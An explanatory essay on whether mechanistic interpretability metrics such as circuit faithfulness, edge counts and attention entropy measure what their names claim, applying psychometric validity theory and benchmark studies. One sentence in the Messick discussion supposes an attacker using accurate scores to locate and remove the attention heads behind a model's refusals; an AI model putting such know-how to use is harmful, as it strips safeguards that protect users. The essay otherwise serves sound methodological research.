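# Construct Validity of Metrics in Mechanistic Interpretability

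## What interpretability metrics are and why their names need checking

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers take a trained network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and try to work out which of its parts do what. They report much of their evidence as scores. For example, one part of a network might be 80% "faithful", and another might have a "specialization" of 0.6. The metric behind each score is a rule that turns measurements of a network into a number. The property in the metric's name is what psychologists call a construct. The metric's construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the number as a measure of that property. Many interpretability metrics are ad hoc, meaning that somebody devised them for one study and named them after a construct without separate evidence that they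 measure it.

### Parts of a network and ways of studying them

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers, called activations, depend on the input. A neuron is a single unit in a layer and has one activation. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers also contain attention heads. An attention head moves information between positions in a text. For each position, it gives a weight to every position it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights.

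A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the routes by which information flows between them. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from another input. The choice matters because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) points out, zeros can cause disruptions that never occur in the intact model.

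Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each item stands for one concept, but researchers still have to identify it. Because a dictionary can have millions of items, language models write a description of each one, and an auto-interpretability score measures how well the description predicts when the item is active. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists several versions of this score: some simulate activations from the description, some have a judge model rate how closely a text matches the description (often from 0 to 3), and some compare responses to matching and non-matching examples.

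### Four metrics

**Circuit faithfulness.** Suppose a model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". Its logit difference is its raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

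Here m is a quantity such as the logit difference, averaged over a set of inputs. Its value is m(M) in the full model, m(C) when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and m(∅) when they ablate everything. If these are 4.0, 3.3 and 0.5, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5), or 80%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses a simpler version without m(∅), which gives 3.3/4.0, or 82.5%, for the same circuit.

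The score can exceed 100%, even though it is written as a percentage. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two types of sentence that mislead the reader at first. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.20 and the other 3.48. The second circuit scored very high even though it imitated the full model poorly, because its preference between the two readings was more than three times as strong as the full model's.

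**Number of edges** is the count of connections in a circuit, and researchers often take a low count to mean that the circuit is simple. To compare networks of different sizes, they can divide by the total number of edges in the network, so 50 edges out of 1,000 is 5%. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls this fraction "minimality", but a circuit with a small fraction of the edges may still contain some that could be removed. The count also depends on what the researcher treats as a node, because the same mechanism has far more edges when the nodes are neurons than when they are whole layers.

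**Attention entropy.** Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) computes it for each position i from the weights A that the head assigns to the N available positions, then averages over positions and divides by the largest possible value:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j} A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}, \qquad \text{entropy} = \frac{1}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H_i$$

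Dividing the entropy of the attention weights by the logarithm of the number of positions gives 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is uniform. With four positions and weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17 before the division and 0.12 after it. Many papers skip the division and report entropy in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

**Class selectivity index.** This one applies to a neuron in a network that sorts inputs into classes, such as pictures into "dog" and "truck":

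$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\text{max}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{max}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

The first term is the neuron's mean response to the class it responds to most, and the second is its mean response to all the other classes. A neuron with means of 3.0 for dogs and 1.0 for everything else scores 2/4, or 0.5. If responses are never negative, the index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (a response to one class only). But a neuron can score as almost perfectly "selective" for one class while responding just as strongly to another. In a network with 1,000 classes, a neuron might have a mean response of 3.0 to dogs, 3.0 to trucks and 0 to the other 998. Its mean response to all classes except dogs is then about 0.003, so it scores 0.998.

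### From a formula to a property

These formulas are mathematically sound, but the risk arises when a researcher computes the number, names it after a property and then draws conclusions about the property. For example, several papers read low attention entropy as specialization, the degree to which a part of a network serves one function rather than several. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout (2023) writes that low entropy can signify that a head is specialized, since the head concentrates on specific parts of the input.

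Low attention entropy does not imply that a head has only one function. A head that always attends to the previous word has entropy close to zero, yet the information it carries forward might help the model join up word fragments in one text, spot a repeated phrase in another and match an adjective to its noun in a third. Conversely, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a whole page has the highest possible entropy, but it might serve only to register which language the page is in. Entropy depends on where a head's attention goes, while its function also depends on what it picks up there and what later layers do with that information.

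A head with low attention entropy may not have a specialized function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that single attention heads, like single neurons, can serve several functions, and that attention patterns often mislead those who study them. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) examined a transformer that makes predictions from tables. Two heads in its first layer had almost the same low normalized entropy, between 0.22 and 0.24, on two datasets. From this comparison, the paper concludes that a head can attend selectively without that attention mattering for the prediction, so it treats entropy as one signal among several. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) is also fairly careful. It bases the label "clearest specialist" on both the head's entropy of 0.298 and where its attention goes, with about 88% falling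 on the previous token (a word or piece of a word). This is decent evidence of a specialized attention pattern, but whether the head has a specialized function is still open.

*RADAR* (2025), a method for detecting whether a language model has already seen the questions in a test, goes much further and derives several differently named scores from one number, the average entropy of all heads in a model. The reasoning score is this average divided by 3.0, "specialization" is 1 minus the reasoning score, and the factual recall score is 1 divided by the average (plus a tiny constant). If the average rises from 1.2 to 2.4, reasoning rises from 0.4 to 0.8, specialization falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and factual recall falls from 0.83 to 0.42.

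The specialization and reasoning scores always add up to 1, so no experiment using them could find a model that is high on both. This may do little harm inside a detector, where a feature only has to be useful and its name doesn't matter. It becomes a problem when a reader takes the names as findings about what the model is doing.

### Computed correctly, repeatable, and rightly named

Three questions about a score are easy to confuse: whether the code computes it correctly, whether redoing the analysis gives the same number, and whether it measures the property it is named after.

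Errors in computing a metric can be subtle. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* warns against averaging a head's attention over several inputs before computing the entropy. If a head puts all its attention on position 1 for one input and on position 2 for another, its entropy is zero both times. Averaging the weights first gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, which makes a sharply focused head look diffuse. The entropy formula in *RADAR*, as printed, sums over all positions in the text instead of averaging, so longer texts raise the entropy even if attention at every position stays equally narrow.

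Even a metric free of such mistakes can give a different value when the analysis is rerun. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, and counts the edges in the smallest circuit that remains faithful. When 23 of these analyses were rerun from scratch with the same random seed, most edge counts were identical, but one went from 18 to 67 at the same accuracy. The edge count from a single run can therefore be a poor measure of the mechanism's size.

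Knowing how a metric is computed and that its results are repeatable doesn't establish that its name is right. Attention entropy is almost perfectly repeatable for a given model and text, but so are quantities that have nothing to do with how the model works.

Most uses of a score, especially comparisons, depend on its name being right. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) compares its image model with an earlier one, DINOv2. In the new model, attention entropy is lower within each head but high when attention is averaged across heads, so each head focuses narrowly while the heads together cover much of the image. The paper takes this as evidence of "spatial specialization". This evidence reasonably supports a claim about where heads attend within an image. It would be much weaker support for a claim that each head has its own job, because neither entropy value measures whether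 a head attends to the same kind of thing across images.

The same goes for choosing between methods or training runs. If a change in training lowers attention entropy, attention has become narrower. Showing that the model has become more specialized or easier to understand takes other evidence. In safety work, a misleading name could do serious harm. Barez and colleagues warn of false confidence, since a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations accurately without capturing the computation that produced them, and a circuit that suffices on test examples can miss backup routes and edge cases.

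### What reviews of the field have found

Reviewers have long complained about the field's metrics. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) found no universal consensus on how to measure interpretability, and found that many of the proposed requirements have different names but overlapping meanings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka count the lack of accepted metrics for faithfulness, completeness and usefulness among the field's main problems. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and list interpretations that looked convincing but later turned out to be false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. None meets all three standards and attention analysis meets none, though these ratings are the paper's judgements, not experimental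 results.

In a November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues show that the problem persists. Researchers judge sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error and sparsity, and circuits by how much behaviour they recover, even where both serve the same purpose. Papers often report selected examples, leave out simple baselines and include little information about reproducibility. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every method on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, and acknowledge that their formulas are not the only correct ones.

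A shared list of dimensions would help, but it does not fix the names. "Faithfulness" alone has at least three meanings in work from 2026:

| Work | What "faithfulness" refers to | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers | 1 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Divergence between the full model's output probabilities and the circuit's | 0 |
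| Barez and colleagues | Agreement between a method's importance scores and the measured effects of interventions | 1, if correlation is the measure |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses "faithfulness" for what Barez and colleagues call a "sufficiency score". Someone comparing faithfulness figures from different papers could be comparing quantities for which a higher value does not mean the same thing.

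Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a related complaint about causal claims under the slogan "Validation is not identification". An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before an observation supports a causal conclusion. For example, when replacing a component's activation changes the output, researchers usually conclude that the component's normal role explains the behaviour. This assumes that the replacement did not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. A high faithfulness score does not test this assumption, and Lin and Liu argue that papers routinely offer the score in its place.

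They audited ten papers, including some of the best known in the field. None had a section stating its identification assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as causal support without separating the two, three did so in part, and two, both written mainly to criticise existing methods, kept them separate. Because the sample was small and hand-picked and had a single coder, the audit shows that some prominent papers conflate the two, but not how common this is.

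A follow-up with two coders found the substitution in 19 of 30 papers under a strict rule and in 26 under a lenient one. The coders' agreement on this point was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The follow-up also found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30 papers. Lin and Liu treat this result as their most robust, but it deserves less weight than they give it because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, which are poor evidence of what sections a paper contains.

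Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would change if that assumption failed. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science by saying that these requirements would apply only to papers that use causal language. In the follow-up, all six papers on sparse autoencoders counted as making the substitution under the strict rule, but only two of the seven on activation patching (swapping activations between inputs) did. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to published demonstrations of how patching can mislead, which seem to have made its users more careful.

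## How construct validity is established

Psychologists faced this problem decades before interpretability researchers did. They had tests named after anxiety and intelligence, but they could not look inside a person to see whether the tests measured those things. From the 1950s on, they developed ways to argue indirectly that a test measures what it is named after, by comparing its scores with other scores, with theory and with experimental results. Most of these methods carry over to neural networks, although networks violate some of their assumptions and make some of the harder validity checks much easier to run.

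### Properties without a criterion

A test is easiest to check when it has a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepts as settling whether the test works. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can compare their scores with how well they later do the job. If the scores predict performance, the employer can use the puzzle without knowing what it measures.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with properties that have no such criterion. A researcher could define hunger, for example, as the time since an animal last ate, but an animal that has spent the day running needs food sooner than one that has slept, so this time is just another imperfect indicator. Expert opinion may be no better. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.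 If the patient's score on a rigidity test conflicts with this rating, there is no good reason to assume that the test is wrong.

The specialization of an attention head also has no error-free measure. A researcher could compare attention entropy with people's judgements of what each head does, or with the effects of ablating it, but these indicators are fallible too.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct by its place in a nomological network, a set of lawlike statements that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The laws can be statistical, and there may be only a few early on. Some must involve observations, since otherwise no result could count against the theory. Learning more about a construct means adding laws to the network or making the existing ones more exact.

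Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.) Using X only to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But calling it a test of "anxiety proneness" does, because ambitious students might also sweat at the news. So they add more imaginary results. X correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly people think under electric shock, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. No single result would prove much, but a theory of anxiety predicts the whole pattern, unlike a theory of ambition.

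A similar network for specialization might include the claims that a specialized head responds to the same kind of thing in many different texts and that ablating it harms one kind of prediction far more than others. If low entropy measures specialization, both claims should hold for low-entropy heads.

A rough criterion can still be a good starting point. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hotter. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and revealed regularities, such as stable melting points, and physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand. We now trust thermometers over touch because of these later findings; the initial agreement with touch was only a reason to take them seriously. An interpretability metric could likewise begin with researchers' impressions of which heads look specialized and, with similar further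 evidence, end up more trustworthy than those impressions.

Evidence can also come from a metric's formula alone. Several studies had measured "empathy" by asking people to predict how a briefly observed stranger would answer a questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl report that a mathematical analysis showed these scores depended on how the judge tends to see people in general, so they could not measure skill at reading a particular person. The two scores in *RADAR* that always add up to 1 have a flaw of this kind.

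Cronbach and Meehl doubted that a single number could sum up construct validity, but they thought researchers could sometimes set bounds. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which has nothing to do with creativity as defined. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance (spread in scores) they have in common, so at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with solving unusual problems in a laboratory, then perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%, though the lower bound is tentative because the test and the laboratory problems might overlap in something other than creativity.

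### When a prediction fails

Suppose a researcher finds that ablating low-entropy heads harms just as many kinds of prediction as ablating high-entropy heads. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations:

- **The measure is bad.** Entropy does not measure specialization.
- **The theory is wrong.** Specialized heads exist and entropy finds them, but ablating one has wide effects, perhaps because many later components use its output.
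- **The experiment was faulty.** For example, replacing activations with zeros may have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to what the heads do.

Researchers cannot tell from a failed prediction alone whether the measure or the theory is wrong. If a great deal of other evidence supports the theory, they should reject the measure, and if the measure has an excellent record, they should reject the theory. Cronbach and Meehl thought most cases in the psychology of their day fell between these extremes, where a failure shows only that the link between measure and theory is unreliable. Interpretability is mostly in that position now because its metrics and theories are both new.

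A researcher who changes the measure or the theory to fit the result has to test the new version on fresh data. Otherwise, any metric could be defended against any finding. Cronbach and Meehl allow test developers to suspect the theory when it disagrees with their test, but warn "This way lies delusion" unless the developers continue their research with a better theory. People who only want to use the test should wait for positive evidence.

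Ten successful predictions about very different things support a metric's construct validity more than ten about similar behaviour, because they are much less likely to have all come true for the same irrelevant reason.

### Separating a property from the method

Two scores can agree because they measure the same property, or because researchers obtained them by the same method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, designed a table of correlations that separates these explanations. The table requires at least two constructs, each measured by at least two methods.

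In an invented example, researchers measure two constructs for each neuron in a language model. The first is the neuron's role in French, meaning how far it serves to process French in particular, and the second is its importance to the model's predictions in general. They measure both constructs with two methods. Recording activations measures the role in French by how much more active the neuron is on French text than on English, and importance by its average activation on all text. Ablation measures the role in French by how much more ablating the neuron harms predictions on French than on English, and importance by the harm to predictions on all text.

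| | French role, recording | Importance, recording | French role, ablation | Importance, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French role, recording** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Importance, recording** | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| **French role, ablation** | **0.62** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| **Importance, ablation** | 0.18 | **0.58** | 0.30 | (0.84) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which say how well each score agrees with itself on repetition. The bold numbers show how well the two methods agree about the same construct. Campbell and Fiske would make four comparisons:

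- The bold numbers should be well above zero. At 0.62 and 0.58, they are. This is convergent validity, and the remaining comparisons concern discriminant validity.
- They should exceed the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method, which are 0.15 and 0.18.
- They should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method, which are 0.35 and 0.30.
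- The constructs should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used. Checking a pattern takes at least three constructs, so this small matrix can't test it.

Suppose another team obtains the same bold numbers, 0.62 and 0.58, but its two recording scores correlate at 0.81 with each other and its two ablation scores at 0.74. Scores that share neither construct nor method correlate at 0.45 and 0.48. This matrix fails to establish construct validity, because a neuron's score depends more on the method than on the construct. The two recording scores might correlate so strongly because some neurons have larger activations than others. These neurons will tend to show both a large difference between French and English and a large average, whatever their function. If the team published only the 0.62, readers would probably think the validation had succeeded.

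Campbell and Fiske found that real matrices often failed in this way. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1937 animal experiment, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, which was about as high as each measure's reliability. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box. The wheel seems to have measured mainly how much the animals ran.

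A test can also lack validity because it correlates too highly with measures of other things. The George Washington Social Intelligence Test had parts that tested memory, comprehension and vocabulary. These correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they correlated with the corresponding parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.31 to 0.48. There was little evidence of a separate ability that could be called "social intelligence". Anyone who proposes a new interpretability score should likewise compare it with simpler quantities such as activation size or layer number. A high correlation with one of them would be evidence against the score's validity.

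Later researchers fitted statistical models to these matrices to estimate how much of each score comes from the construct and how much from the method. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent proposal to update the framework, these models often fail to reach a solution, and specialists disagree about which version to use. The original comparisons need only a table of correlations, so they are probably the better starting point for interpretability researchers.

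### Reliability and error

Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as two regions of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring something, and validity is agreement between very different ways. Classical test theory, the oldest mathematical treatment of test scores, deals with the reliability end. It splits each observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

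$$X = T + E$$

The true score is the average that the same procedure would give if repeated endlessly. Despite its name, it need not have anything to do with the construct. For example, an attention head has a true score for attention entropy whether or not entropy measures specialization.

If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores is the sum of the other two variances, and reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

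$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(E)}$$

If the true scores of a set of heads have a variance of 8 and the errors have a variance of 2, reliability is 8/10, or 0.8.

Error weakens correlations. When the errors in two scores are unrelated, the correlation that a researcher observes is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

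Suppose two measures of specialization have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.72, and their true scores correlate at 0.80. The observed correlation is then 0.80 × √(0.50 × 0.72) = 0.48. A researcher who ignored reliability might conclude that the measures capture different things, when the correlation is low mainly because of noise.

Dividing 0.48 by 0.60 reverses the formula and recovers 0.80, but this correction depends on good estimates of reliability. With estimates of 0.40 and 0.50, it would give an impossible correlation of 1.07. If the errors are related, for instance because both scores come from the same unusual sample of text, they can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

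Classical test theory puts all error into one term, which works poorly for networks. A person's score may change on a retest because they are tired or remember the questions, but a network given the same input twice will usually produce the same activations, so its scores can look perfectly reliable if the researcher changes nothing. It is more useful to measure how much a score varies with choices that should not matter, such as which texts the researcher used or how they ablated a head.

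Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed later, splits error by source to answer this. Suppose an analysis of heads' importance scores finds these variances (again invented):

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between heads | 0.50 |
| Differences that depend on the sample of text | 0.10 |
| Differences that depend on the type of ablation | 0.30 |
| Everything else | 0.10 |

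With one text sample and one type of ablation, the lasting differences make up 0.50 of a total variance of 1.00, so the generalizability coefficient, the counterpart of reliability, is 0.50. Suppose the researcher can measure each head ten times. Averaging over ten text samples with one type of ablation divides the text variance and the remainder by ten but leaves the ablation variance unchanged, so the coefficient is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.01 + 0.30 + 0.01), or 0.61. Using five text samples with each of two types of ablation also takes ten measurements, but raises the coefficient to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.01), or 0.74. In this example, no amount of additional text would make up for using only one type of ablation.

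This coefficient is about comparisons between heads. If a different type of ablation raised every head's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but a claim that some head's importance is 0.6 would no longer hold.

### Three views of what validity is

Psychologists broadly agree that these kinds of evidence are useful, but disagree about what validity is. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick defines it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. On this view, validity is a property of how people interpret a score rather than of the test, so the same score might support one interpretation and not another.

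Messick names two main threats. A measure may cover too little of the construct ("construct underrepresentation"), or it may respond to things outside the construct ("construct-irrelevant variance"). Attention entropy suffers from both when people read it as specialization, since it misses what a head picks up and, without normalization, tends to rise with the length of the text. Messick then divides the evidence into six aspects, and each of them suggests a question about this reading of entropy:

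| Aspect | Question about entropy as a measure of specialization |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the texts cover the range of things that the head might do? |
| Substantive | Is there a tested account of how having one function leads to narrow attention? |
| Structural | Does averaging over positions suit a head that acts at only a few of them? |
| Generalizability | Do the scores hold for other texts and other models? |
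| External | Do they relate as expected to other measures, including measures of different constructs? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? |

The consequential aspect is the most controversial. Messick separates harm caused by a faulty measure from harm that follows from an accurate one. If an engineer removed a head because its low entropy suggested that it had a single unwanted function, and the model lost some other ability, the harm would count against the measure. If an attacker used an accurate score to find and remove the heads behind a model's refusals, the harm would be a matter for policy. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the meaning of scores and their use. This seems right for interpretability, where a score can be useful even if it doesn't measure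 the property it is named after.

Kane treats validation as the evaluation of an argument. Whoever proposes an interpretation sets out each inference from the observed performance to the final conclusion or decision, along with the assumptions it needs. Others can then check whether the argument is complete and coherent and whether its assumptions are plausible. For attention entropy, it might go like this:

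1. The code computes entropy correctly for these texts.
2. The head would have similar entropy on other texts.
3. Low entropy shows that the head has one function.
4. Because the head has one function, it is safe to edit.

Most papers would have decent evidence for step 1 and perhaps step 2, but not for step 3. A big advantage of Kane's approach is that it shows where evidence is missing. It also requires no more evidence than the claim needs, so a paper that claims only that a head attends narrowly can stop after step 2. Lin and Liu similarly ask authors to list the assumptions behind causal claims.

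In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that the discussion of validity had become needlessly complicated. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In their view, correlations that match the expected pattern may be evidence of validity but do not define it. They want researchers to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

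This is the most demanding of the three views. To defend entropy as a measure of specialization, a researcher would have to show that specialization is a real property that differs between heads and that changing it changes entropy. A head that always attends to the previous word would complicate this defense, because its entropy would stay the same no matter how many ways later layers used its output.

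The requirement that the attribute exist may also disqualify some metrics. The number of edges in a circuit certainly exists once a researcher has decided what counts as a node. It is much less clear whether the mechanism has a simplicity that doesn't depend on the choice of nodes. If it doesn't, then on this view nothing can be a valid measure of that simplicity, though Messick and Kane could still accept a more limited interpretation.

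### When the subjects are parts of a network

The subjects in psychology are usually people, but in interpretability they may be heads, layers, whole models, or copies of one model trained from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). A correlation found among one kind of subject need not hold among another. For example, the low-entropy heads within every model could matter most for a task even if models with lower average entropy do worse at it. Evidence about heads therefore can't validate a score that researchers use to compare models.

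The subjects are also not independent. The heads of a model learned from the same data at the same time, and heads in one layer receive the same input. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter when someone estimates an average. If k models have m heads each, and heads in the same model are correlated at ρ, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

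With ten models of 100 heads each and a ρ of 0.2, the 1,000 heads provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A significance test that treats them as 1,000 separate subjects will greatly understate the uncertainty. Heads from a single model, however many there are, cannot show how much a result depends on that model's particular training.

Campbell and Fiske's method assumes a sample with an adequate range, because correlations shrink when the subjects hardly differ. If a researcher studies only the 20 heads in a known circuit, all of them may be important, and two good measures of importance could show almost no correlation.

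Unlike psychologists studying people, interpretability researchers can observe and alter every part of the network they study. Messick thought that studying the processes behind people's answers was possibly the most illuminating kind of evidence, but the simplest method he could suggest was to ask people to think aloud. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the psychologist Porteus supported his maze test as a measure of "planfulness" by showing that patients did worse on it after brain surgery, but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. An interpretability researcher can run the equivalent experiment on thousands of components in an afternoon and restore each one afterwards. They can also build a small network whose mechanism they know in advance. Researchers can therefore get the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues ask for, at least for properties they know how to change.

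However, it is easier to change a score than the property it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl discuss the effects of coaching on mental tests. If coaching raises a pupil's score, the rise is evidence for the test's validity if their schoolwork also improves, and evidence against it if not. Researchers can similarly lower a network's attention entropy by training for it directly, but they then need evidence other than the entropy score to tell whether the underlying property has changed too.

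### Validity research on AI benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have so far applied these ideas mostly to models' behaviour. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued in 2021 that the study of algorithmic fairness should use measurement theory, and more recent work has applied it to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare models.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) asks which view of validity suits claims that a language model can "reason". He rejects the causal view because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. He considers whether mechanistic interpretability could identify such an attribute, but notes that its successes mostly concern narrow matters, such as the location of Paris or how a model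 does addition. He also finds that Messick and Kane offer too little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

Freiesleben therefore returns to Cronbach and Meehl, arguing that developers should write down a nomological network before they write any questions. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which breaks reasoning down into tasks such as continuing a sequence and relates it to other abilities. Developers would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether this score correlates with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the network predicts. When a prediction fails, he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

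This is a theory of human minds, and Freiesleben accepts that models may need a different one. But he argues that starting from the human theory keeps words like "reasoning" close to what people understand by them. He also quotes the objection from Borsboom and colleagues that few psychological terms, if any, can be identified by their place in a network. He replies that giving many tests to one model is much easier than giving them to one person, so the networks for models could be far richer.

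There is no established theory of attention heads to play the role of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, so a nomological network for head specialization would have to start almost from nothing. However, Freiesleben's case against the causal view is weaker for interpretability metrics, because an experiment can address whether a head contributes to one kind of prediction or to many, while it is hard to determine whether a model really has reasoning inside it.

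The largest study of this kind is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), who include Jacobs and Wallach. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, then compared the model rankings from the other 48. They could not fill in a full Campbell and Fiske matrix because existing benchmarks don't measure every concept by every method. Instead, they grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as "reasoning" or "bias", and compared correlations within and between groups. Because models from the same family resemble each other, they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole families. Interpretability researchers could similarly resample whole models instead of single heads.

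Capability benchmarks agreed with each other, but benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as well as benchmarks for the same concept, so they did not distinguish knowledge from reasoning, for example. Safety benchmarks meant to measure refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others for the same concept. Desai and colleagues sensibly don't conclude that these benchmarks are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several different things.

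Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) looked like an exception, because models that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other. Desai and colleagues treat them as distinct concepts, but one would also expect a strong inverse correlation if both measured a single tendency to refuse from opposite ends. Elsewhere in the study, they ignore the sign of a correlation when judging whether two concepts are distinct, and by that rule the evidence that these two are distinct is weak.

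Desai and colleagues found large effects of method in their analysis of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They estimated how strongly a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted agreement between two benchmarks. When they distinguished three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept vanished. Similarly, the gender and race versions of one bias benchmark agreed better than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. These results are much like the activity wheel results of 1937, and a researcher who compares only scores based on ablation could easily get similar ones.

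The study also tested individual benchmarks. BBQ, a well-known test of bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might one that is bad at reasoning. The average correlation of BBQ's accuracy score with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues take this as a sign that BBQ may measure reasoning.

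This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy is a poor measure of bias, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning. Stronger models tend to do better on almost everything, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this general ability. The other bias benchmarks also correlate poorly with each other, so BBQ accuracy could easily correlate more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with them. Metrics of network components have a similar problem if some heads or neurons are more active than others, because many scores will then correlate even if they are meant to measure different things.

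## Scale types and what may be done with a score

Even if a score measures the right property, it may not support every comparison made with it. Someone who reports that one neuron is twice as selective as another, or that a circuit recovers 87% of a model's behaviour, assumes that ratios between scores correspond to something in the network, but sometimes only the order of the scores does. Measurement theory can show which comparisons a score supports, and many of the checks need only the score's formula and some arithmetic.

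### Four types of scale

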